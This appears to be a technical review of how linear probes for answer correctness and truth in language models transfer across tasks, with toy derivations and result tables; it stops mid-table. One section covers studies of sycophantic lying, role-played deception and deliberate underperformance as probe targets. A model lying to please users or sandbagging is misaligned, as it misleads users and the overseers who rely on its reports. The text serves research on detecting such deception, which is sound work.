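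Azizian and colleagues go further than their results support when they describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal and treat the geometry as the cause of the failures. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and the cosine between two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would rarely exceed 0.05. A correlation of 0.59 means that the cosine accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer. The correlation is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the pairs are drawn from the same seven probes and so aren't independent.

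They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. These probes classified as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of datasets, the probes shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This low overlap is weaker evidence of a difference between tasks than it appears, because when two dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. Two probes could use entirely different dimensions and still rank every answer the same way.

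Another explanation in the paper is that activations from different tasks form separate clusters, but a cluster's position does not affect how a probe ranks the answers inside it.

Other experiments also suggest that probes transfer poorly between very different tasks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on errors in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Probes trained on ARC-Challenge reached only 0.63 to 0.69, so there was little signal to transfer. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), linear probes trained on two question-answering datasets did poorly on a third.

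Probes have transferred better between sets of factual questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, before it began its answer. The probes also worked on a range of other knowledge datasets. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes that used several layers and were trained partly on perturbed data lost only 5 to 16 percentage points when applied to conversational questions and questions about particular entities instead of TriviaQA.

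### Combining probes from other tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets at once and tested on the seventh, to see whether probes trained on one dataset fail on others only because one dataset is too narrow. AUROC still fell substantially on every target. A more flexible classifier, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

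If a model gets most arithmetic questions right and most obscure trivia questions wrong, a probe trained on a mixture of the two can reduce its training error by detecting which task a question comes from. That part of the probe is useless on a new task. The right direction may also have been some combination of the other six that training failed to find without examples from the target task.

The next test removes this second possibility. Azizian and colleagues took the six probes from the other datasets, θ₁ to θ₆, and allowed only weighted sums of them:

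θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

They then fitted the six weights and an offset to the target's own labels. If the target's direction lay in the subspace spanned by the other six directions, this restricted probe should have done about as well as one free to use all 3,584 dimensions. It did worse, so at least part of the useful direction lay outside the subspace.

The part of the target's direction outside the source probes' subspace may be small, however. Suppose two source probes lie along the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space, and the target's correct and incorrect answers differ along (1, 1, 1). The best combination of the sources is (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.82 with the target's direction, so most of that direction lies in the subspace. If the class means are two standard deviations apart and the answers scatter equally in every direction, the target's own probe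 has an AUROC of 0.92, and a probe restricted to the subspace has 0.88. Noise in the source probes would lower the restricted probe's score further.

A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But identical directions would also add up without loss, so the result mainly rules out directions that oppose each other. It also means that one direction can separate correct from incorrect answers on all seven tasks, even though training on six did not find it. Ying and colleagues build on a similar result to argue that general and narrow truth directions coexist.

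### Good transfer despite a low cosine

A direction computed on one task can help a great deal on another even when the cosine between the two tasks' directions is low, so a low cosine doesn't mean that the tasks represent correctness independently. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They gave models a question followed by each of several candidate answers, and used 50 questions to compute the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect candidates. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose activation lay furthest in the direction of this difference. They compared the results with a baseline that picks the answer the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

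Armstrong and colleagues obtained directions from ARC-Challenge, from high-school biology questions in the exam benchmark MMLU, and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17. They conclude that models use geometrically independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer. For two of the models, the table lists the cosines and the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. The comparison of angles did not include HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage.

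| Model | Target task | Cosine with ARC direction | Change using ARC direction | Change using target's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU biology | 0.04 to 0.16 | +20.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | −0.02 | +4.8 | +41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | HellaSwag | – | −11.0 | +6.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU biology | 0.25 | +19.7 | +7.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA | 0.30 | +12.9 | +38.1 |
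| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | – | −16.7 | −4.7 |

The biology rows are evidence against treating directions with a low cosine as independent. In Qwen, the ARC and biology directions are at least 80 degrees apart, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology from 40.3% to 60.7%. In Gemma, the cosine was higher but the gain was about the same. Gemma's ARC direction was also slightly closer to the TruthfulQA direction than to the biology direction, but it helped less on TruthfulQA than on biology.

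Noise is one likely reason for the low cosine between the ARC and biology directions. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 examples, and in Qwen it did no better than the baseline on biology itself. If repeat estimates of the ARC direction agreed at a hypothetical 0.6 and those of the biology direction at a hypothetical 0.05, the attenuation formula would give an observed cosine of about 0.17 even if the true directions were identical. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions differ when one of them is barely measurable.

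Transfer can also be good when a low cosine is accurate. Suppose the cosine is 0.1, and the distance between the mean activations of correct and incorrect biology answers is 15 times the standard deviation of biology answers along the ARC direction. The means are then 1.5 standard deviations apart along that direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

The TruthfulQA rows fit the idea of separate directions better, because the direction from TruthfulQA itself worked far better there than the one from ARC. The drop on HellaSwag is harder to interpret, because directions from HellaSwag itself also did worse than the baseline in both Gemma and a third model, Llama 3.2 1B. Choosing a natural continuation is close to what a language model's probabilities already measure, so the baseline may be hard to beat.

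Similarity of subject did not reliably predict transfer either. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, but its direction helped more on world history (+13.5 points in Qwen and +22.4 in Gemma) than on physics (+5.3 and −4.6). Physics questions may require more calculation, which would fit the isolation of mathematics in Azizian and colleagues' results.

### Different directions within a single task

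Changing the prompt can produce a large angle between probe directions even when the task and the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and another on the same statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and the cue "Answer:" after them. For simple facts about cities, the two probes were almost at right angles. Probes trained on prompts that all asked for a judgment of the statement, but in different words, were closely aligned with one another.

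When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the cue at the end, the truth direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept the cue and replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, the direction moved away from the one for bare statements, but less than it did with the real question. If the wording around a sentence can turn a truth direction by almost 90 degrees, a low cosine between two datasets' directions may partly reflect their format. But format cannot explain all the results in the seven-dataset study. Azizian and colleagues describe TriviaQA as a reading-comprehension set with accompanying passages, and probes trained on it still transferred to Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

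Armstrong and colleagues found that their ARC direction, obtained from short answers in a fixed layout, did not help choose among five answers that a model had written freely to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute this to the change from short answers to full sentences.

Adding steps to a task has a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues asked whether exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The subject was the same, but the first probe missed most of the information that the second one found. Performance dropped as soon as the list grew to three cities, when it was no longer enough for the model to check whether every city was in the country.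 In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step calculations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step ones. Harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the loss.

### Setting a threshold for an unseen task

Someone using a probe on an unfamiliar task could try to compensate with a cautious threshold. Azizian and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that should let no more than a set share of wrong answers pass as correct. They set the limit at 30%, trained and calibrated the probe on six tasks, and applied it to the seventh.

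With its default threshold, the probe passed 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Standard conformal prediction lowered the average to 25%, but the probe still passed at least 47% in the worst fifth. The method's guarantee doesn't cover a new task, because it holds only if the new questions resemble those used for calibration. A stricter version designed for multiple tasks passed only 9% of wrong answers on average, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct ones. If a probe ranks the answers to a new task badly, no threshold can let most of the correct ones through and stop most of the wrong ones.

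## Can shared and task-specific directions exist side by side?

A model can have one direction that separates true from false on many tasks and others that do so on only one. A probe trained on a single task usually mixes the two. If the task-specific part dominates, the probe fails on other tasks even though a shared direction exists, so poor probe transfer does not show that nothing is shared. The evidence for a shared truth direction is good across ordinary kinds of statement but much weaker for lying to please a user.

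### How a shared direction can go unnoticed

In a hypothetical model, activations have only three dimensions. In task A, true examples centre on (1, 3, 0) and false ones on (−1, −3, 0). In task B, true examples centre on (1, 0, 3) and false ones on (−1, 0, −3). On average, true and false examples differ along the first axis in both tasks, along the second only in A, and along the third only in B. Every example also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension.

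Because the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe for each task points along its mean difference, (1, 3, 0) for A and (1, 0, 3) for B. Each has an AUROC above 0.99 on its own task. The cosine between them is 1/(√10 × √10) = 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. When A's probe scores B's examples, the gap between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations, is

separation = 2 × (1, 3, 0)·(1, 0, 3) / √10 = 0.63

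which gives an AUROC of Φ(0.63/√2) = 0.67. Yet a probe along the first axis alone has a separation of 2 on both tasks and an AUROC of 0.92. Training on A did not find this probe because the second axis separates A's examples three times as well as the first.

Shared and task-specific directions exist side by side in the case of negation. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones, although the general direction t_G worked on both. Bürger and colleagues also found that two dimensions were still enough to separate true from false for statements joined by "and" or "or", and for statements in German.

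### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions form a spectrum. Some work for every kind of truth, some for a few, and some for only one. The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements each for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, half of them true. The false versions insert "not", change a number or substitute wrong information, so a probe cannot succeed by learning only one of these changes. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, each followed by a verdict on whether the action is wrong.

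The sycophancy set consists of the model's own answers to exam questions in science and mathematics. The model first answers a question without any context, and Ying and colleagues treat that answer as its belief. They then ask again, adding a biography of an invented expert who prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, they count it as a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert prefers the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish lies from honest answers by detecting agreement. Llama 70B lied in this way only 8.5% of the time.

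In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against the user's request, so Ying and colleagues count it as a lie and a false statement as honest. They also use three existing tests of deception, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. A probe trained on definitional truth, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Poulis and colleagues point out that these tasks are of similar difficulty, so the result may not extend to statements that take several steps to check. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the same probes had an average AUROC of only about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude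 that a general direction exists but that training on one set fails to find it. They report that Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted transfer between sets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

In the other direction, the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which becomes 0.72 if its sign is flipped. This is what one would expect from a probe that partly tracks literal truth, because the labels in its training set are reversed. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used for negation describes this case too, if p is +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the prompt that asks for dishonesty. The difference between honest and lying answers is then

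ordinary prompt: 2(t_P + t_G)
inverted prompt: 2(t_P − t_G)

Only t_P has the same sign in both sets. It tracks whether a statement is what the user asked for, not whether the statement is true. A probe that works on both sets therefore can't rely on literal truth alone, and "general truth direction" may be the wrong name for the direction it uses.

### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this method for removing protected attributes from a model's representations. It has three steps:

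1. Train a probe and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Subtract each activation's component along w, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the result, which gives a direction at right angles to the first, and repeat.

Ying and colleagues' version, Stratified INLP, removes the general directions first. They ran INLP on all the sets together and removed five directions. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also did well across the sets. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. The number of directions removed before the final stage is 14 in the main text but 21 or 22 in the appendix.

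In the final stage, they ran INLP on each set separately and extracted four directions from each. Most of these directions classified their own set accurately but were near chance on the others. The poor transfer is unsurprising because the earlier stages had removed what the sets had in common. It is more informative that each set still had directions that classified it accurately after that removal.

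However, what was left may not represent truth. A model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce misleading cues. For example, if false fictional statements often differ from true ones in style, a direction for that style would look like a direction for fictional truth. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) raises the same problem for sets of hallucinated answers, whose directions may be nearly orthogonal only because the sets use different prompt templates or labelling conventions.

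INLP can also extract more directions than there are separate truth features. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that a linear classifier can sometimes still separate two classes quite well after INLP has removed a direction. This can happen even when the classes differ in only one way. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean difference is (2, 1) and the variances are 16 and 1. The discriminant, (0.125, 1), has an AUROC of 0.79. Projecting it out leaves the direction (1, −0.125), which still has an AUROC of 0.63, so INLP finds two directions for a single difference between the classes. Projecting out the mean difference instead would leave no direction that separates them.

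### Erasing one kind of truth

Directions shared by some kinds of truth but not others call for a different method. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves them with no covariance with a label. For a true/false label, the edit is

h′ = h − δ (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, w = Σ⁻¹δ is the discriminant and μ is the overall mean. The discriminant measures how far an activation leans towards "true", and the edit then subtracts the matching amount of the mean difference. Afterwards both classes have the same mean, and no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

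*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the AUROC can still differ from 0.5 after erasure, because it depends on how the scores rank rather than on their mean. For example, the scores 0, 0, 3 and the scores 1, 1, 1 have the same mean, but if each score in the first group is paired with each in the second, the first group's score is higher in only a third of the pairs.

Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while the others still worked on their own sets. But some of those other probes no longer transferred to certain other sets, even though neither the source nor the target was the erased kind.

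Shared and task-specific directions can exist side by side, as an example with four tasks shows. Suppose the class means are at ±(3, 0, 0) for A, ±(3, 3, 0) for B, ±(0, 3, 0) for C and ±(3, 0, 3) for D, with unit noise. B's probe has an AUROC above 0.99 on both C and D. Erasing A removes the first axis. After retraining, B's probe uses only the second axis, so it still works on C, but its AUROC on D drops to 0.5. D's own probe still works because it can use the third axis. The transfer from B to D, unlike the transfer from B to C, therefore depended on a direction that A also used.

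Ying and colleagues then fitted a model that explains all the transfer scores by directions shared among different groups of sets. The fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six sets and little to directions private to one. But the fitting procedure penalises total weight, and one direction shared by several sets adds less weight than a separate direction for each, so the low weight on private directions is partly a result of the procedure. The selective failures after erasure are more direct evidence that some directions are shared by only a few kinds of truth.

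### Sycophantic lying before and after chat training

Chat training seems to separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods. As already described, probe transfer dropped from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama 70B. It also dropped in Llama 8B, from 0.74 to 0.59. The probe directions for ordinary and sycophantic falsehoods were also less similar in the chat models.

This fits with other evidence that chat training changes some directions and not others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar before and after post-training, while the refusal direction changed. If the direction for ordinary truth stays the same, the lower AUROC probably comes from a change in how the model represents sycophantic answers.

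The effect is less certain in the two Qwen models, where it appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularised the probes much more strongly. In addition, the sycophancy set consists of each model's own answers, so a base model and its chat version may be lying about different questions, which could explain some of the fall in AUROC. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the training could have changed the behaviour and the geometry separately.

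The layer researchers examine also matters for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user is right. Their directions began to diverge around layer 10.

### When a joint probe succeeds without a shared direction

The evidence for a direction that covers both ordinary truth and sycophantic lying comes largely from the probe trained on all the sets, but a joint probe can succeed even when the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose task A has class means at ±(3, 0) and task B at ±(0, 3), again with unit noise. Each task's probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the other task. A joint probe can add the two tasks' directions to get (1, 1), which separates the class means by 2 × 3/√2 = 4.24 on each task and gives an AUROC above 0.99 on both. Ying and colleagues suggest in their discussion that general directions may be combinations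 of specific ones, and offer this as a reason why general directions steered the model less well than specific ones.

INLP can find several seemingly general directions even when the tasks share none. For example, if two tasks each have their own copy of the two-dimensional example from the discussion of INLP, in separate dimensions, the first joint probe has an AUROC of 0.71 on both tasks. After INLP removes that probe's direction, the next probe has an AUROC of 0.59 on both.

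Activations from only two tasks often can't show whether the tasks have a shared direction alongside their task-specific ones. In the three-axis example, the mean differences are two vectors 84 degrees apart, and nothing in the plane they span marks one axis as shared. The claim that the first axis is shared becomes testable only when it predicts something about a third task.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It compares factual sycophancy, where a model gives in to a false claim, with opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

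| Model | Test set | Factual probe | Opinion probe | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the mean differences for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and the probes transferred well, so the two kinds share a direction. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11 and the probes transferred poorly, yet the joint probe did as well as the specialised ones.

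If Llama's noise were equal in all directions, adding two vectors with a cosine of −0.11 would have reduced the AUROC to about 0.82, because of noise along the other task's direction. The joint probe scored 0.92, which is compatible with two explanations. Examples of each kind may hardly vary along the other's direction, in which case adding that direction would not lower the AUROC. Or the two kinds may share a direction that neither single probe found.

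### Testing on a task left out of training

To tell whether a joint probe has found a shared direction or a sum of task-specific ones, researchers can train it on several tasks and test it on one that was left out. The probe will help on the new task only if it has found a shared direction.

Extending the two toy examples to seven tasks, each with a private axis of strength 3, shows what each reading predicts. In one version, the tasks also share an axis of strength 1. The joint probe is the sum of the individual probes.

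| | Own probe | Joint probe, all seven tasks | Joint probe, target left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and private axes | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Private axes only | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In both versions the joint probe does well when its training data includes the target and much worse when it does not. This reconciles Ying and colleagues' results with those of Azizian and colleagues. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every set they tested it on. Azizian and colleagues' probes did almost as well as specialised ones when trained on all seven datasets, but poorly on a dataset left out of training.

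We can tell the two readings apart by checking whether the score on the left-out task is above chance. In Azizian and colleagues' experiment, it was slightly above chance. At its default threshold, the probe accepted 52% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones on datasets it was not trained on. The seven tasks therefore seem to share something, but too little for a useful detector.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer with this test. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions, common-sense questions and claims for fact-checking. They compared a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone with probes trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. The table shows the average AUROC on the three datasets other than TruthfulQA for the five instruction-tuned models.

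| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets, target left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Private directions alone could not produce these gains. In three GPT-2 models the joint probe reached only 0.50 to 0.56, but those models are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

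The averages probably overstate how general the shared direction is. They exclude a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval was almost perfect. The improvement over the TruthfulQA probe may also have come from including one similar dataset rather than from combining several, because a probe trained on the science questions alone might have done just as well on the common-sense questions. A fairer comparison would be with the best single-dataset probe for each target dataset.

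Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and larger experiment in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets that covered 17 types of task. They trained a probe on 14 types and tested it on the other three: sentence completion, short-answer questions and summarisation. Its accuracy was about 70%, 14 percentage points higher than that of a probe trained on one dataset. Adding datasets helped more than adding examples, and an average of 10 examples per dataset was enough for good performance.

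A shared direction would explain why more datasets help. In the toy example with a shared axis, each task's private direction points a different way, so the private parts matter less as the number of tasks k grows. The AUROC on a left-out task is

AUROC = Φ(√2 / √(1 + 9/k))

which rises from 0.67 with one source task to 0.81 with six and 0.90 with forty. More examples of the same task would leave its private direction as strong as before. A score near chance after training on two or three tasks is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is shared.

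A good score on a left-out task shows that the tasks share some feature, but that feature need not be truth. Liu and colleagues had GPT models write many of the wrong answers, so their datasets could also share traces of machine-written text. The Liu and Cho studies tested answers supplied to the model, while Azizian and colleagues tested answers the model had produced itself. This difference may partly explain why the first two studies found better transfer.

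The closest available result on sycophantic lying is that transfer to it from ordinary statements is weak in the chat models, which suggests a small shared component at most. A more direct test would train on all the other sets, including the expectation-inverted set and the three deception tests, and hold out only the sycophantic answers.

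## Why does a cosine weighted by the data track probe transfer so closely?

Mahalanobis cosine similarity tracks probe transfer closely because it almost directly measures it. It compares the source probe with a second probe trained on labelled target data, weighting dimensions by how much the target's activations vary along them. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target. If the second probe is good, its scores nearly match the labels, so a source probe whose scores correlate with them must also separate the classes. This explains how a probe can transfer well despite a low plain cosine. But the measure requires target labels, and anyone who has those could test the source probe directly. It applies to probe transfer, not to steering or training transfer.

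### A correlation between two probes' scores

Let w be the source probe's direction, v the direction of a reference probe trained on the target, and Σ the covariance of the target's activations, with both classes taken together. Then

weighted cosine = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

The source probe gives an activation h the score w·h. Over the target's examples, the variance of these scores is wᵀΣw, and their covariance with the reference probe's scores is wᵀΣv. The fraction is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores. The plain cosine leaves out Σ, so it is the correlation the scores would have if the activations varied equally and independently in every dimension.

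Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their truth datasets have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Weights on the other dimensions hardly affect a probe's scores, so training barely constrains them. Suppose two probes both have a weight of 1 on a dimension where the target's variance is 1, and independent random weights of about 0.1 on 900 dimensions where it is 0.001. Their plain cosine is about 0.1, because the random weights make up nine-tenths of each vector's squared length. Weighting by the target's variance raises the cosine to about 0.99.

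Real probes show this instability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of 150 probes five times on different parts of the same data. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of a probe was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. Multiplying each weight vector by the covariance raised the median to 0.99. The weighted cosine contains this more stable vector, Σv.

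The plain cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that raw cosines for different splits of one model's data ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the weighted cosine if each probe's weights are adjusted to keep its scores the same.

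Some papers give a similar name to the opposite weighting. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes a "whitened cosine" with the inverse of the covariance, which gives most weight to the dimensions that vary least. The inverse suits mean differences, whereas probe weights need the covariance. If a and b are mean differences and the probes are w = Σ⁻¹a and v = Σ⁻¹b, then wᵀΣv = aᵀΣ⁻¹b, so the two calculations agree. Applying the inverse to probe weights would magnify their noise.

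### How closely it tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues plotted the AUROC of each source probe on each target against both the weighted and the plain cosine between the two probes. A linear fit to AUROC had an R² of 0.98 with the weighted cosine and 0.56 with the plain one. The plain cosine was near zero both for pairs that transferred well, such as definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99), and for pairs that did not, such as sycophantic lying to definitional truth (0.60).

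That result came from one model and one subject. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (June 2026), Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, three of the four original authors, extended it to 24 datasets: the ten truth and deception datasets, six on classifying gender from text, and eight standard language tasks, such as review sentiment and news topics. They used half of each target dataset to obtain the reference probe and the covariance, and the other half to measure the source probe's AUROC. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit for three versions of the cosine.

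| Model and datasets | Plain cosine | Weighted by each coordinate's variance | Weighted by full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truth | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, language tasks | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truth | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truth | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

At three other layers of Llama 70B, the R² for the fully weighted cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99. The measure works only if it accounts for the correlations between activation coordinates. The middle column shows that using only the variances of individual coordinates is not enough.

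The result is most surprising for the language tasks, because many of their labels are unrelated. If a probe for positive reviews succeeds or fails at classifying news topics, that is a coincidence of how the activations are arranged. The weighted cosine tracked transfer even in these cases. A high value therefore shows only that the source probe happens to sort the target's examples correctly, not that the two tasks share a concept.

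### From the covariance to a near-straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also derived the relationship mathematically, assuming that the target's two classes are equally common and that a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class.

1. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_within the average covariance within the classes. Each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, which adds (δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ to the covariance:

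   Σ = Σ_within + ¼δδᵀ

2. Let s be the source probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target, which is the gap between the classes' average scores in within-class standard deviations:

   s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_within w)

   In these units, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is normal with mean s and variance 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

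   AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

3. Take the linear discriminant, v = Σ_within⁻¹δ, as the reference probe. No linear probe has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Its value is z = √(δᵀΣ_within⁻¹δ), known as the Fisher distance of the task.

4. Scale w so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1, which makes w·δ equal to s. From step 3, Σ_within v = δ and v·δ = z². Step 1 then gives

   covariance of the two probes' scores = s(1 + z²/4)
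   variance of the source's scores = 1 + s²/4
   variance of the reference's scores = z²(1 + z²/4)

   and dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives

   weighted cosine = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

For a given target, the weighted cosine and the AUROC therefore both depend on the source probe only through s. The weighted cosine is 0 if the source probe does not separate the classes at all, and 1 if it separates them as well as the best linear probe. As the Fisher distance grows, the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²). The table compares this limit with the AUROC.

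| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + weighted cosine/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As s grows, the AUROC and the weighted cosine both rise quickly and then level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight curve. Its slope is 1/√π, or 0.564, at s = 0, rises to 0.63 at s = √2, and then falls towards zero. A straight line with the initial slope gives impossible AUROCs, up to 1.06, when the weighted cosine is above about 0.9. Most of the slopes that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte fitted to real activations were slightly below 0.564, as expected if some pairs fall on the flat part of the curve.

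The Fisher distance changes the slope only by a factor of 1/√(1 + 4/z²), which is within 0.5% of 1 once z exceeds 20. Tasks with quite different Fisher distances can therefore fall on the same line.

Statisticians already knew the expression s/√(4 + s²). Luck and Hutson (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, give it as the correlation between a measurement and a two-way label when the two groups are the same size. With that in mind, the closed form in step 4 turns out to be a ratio:

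weighted cosine = (correlation of source scores with labels) / (correlation of reference scores with labels)

If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the denominator is close to 1, and the weighted cosine nearly equals the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target's labels. Psychologists have published tables for converting between this correlation and AUROC, including Salgado's (2018) *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen’s d*, which covers 500 values. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that most of the results they use are textbook ones. They add the link between these results and the angle between two probes.

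The earlier three-axis example, in which two tasks share a weak axis and each has a strong one of its own, shows the calculation in numbers. The source probe is (1, 3, 0) and the target's own probe is (1, 0, 3), with a plain cosine of 0.10. The target's class means are at ±(1, 0, 3) with unit noise. Over the target's examples, the source probe's scores have a variance of 10 from noise and 1 from the class difference, or 11 in total. The reference probe's scores have a variance of 10 + 100 = 110, and the covariance between the two is 1 + 10 = 11. This gives

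weighted cosine = 11 / √(11 × 110) = 0.316
predicted AUROC = 0.5 + 0.316/√π = 0.678

The exact AUROC is 0.673. The prediction is slightly high mainly because the Fisher distance is only 6.3. The same line gives a prediction of 0.556 for the plain cosine of 0.10.

### Four conditions under which it fails

The covariance has to include the difference between the classes. With Σ_within instead of Σ, the weighted cosine becomes s/z, which keeps rising in proportion to s while the AUROC levels off. Using Σ_within reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.83 on the original truth data. In the three-axis example, the weighted cosine is then 0.1, the same as the plain cosine, because the noise is equal in all directions.

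The source direction can come from any method, but the reference has to be close to the discriminant. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference of class means. The earlier two-dimensional example, with a mean difference of (2, 1) and within-class variances of 16 and 1, shows why. The table compares two source probes that each use only one dimension.

| Source probe | AUROC on the target | Weighted cosine with mean difference | Weighted cosine with discriminant |
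|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
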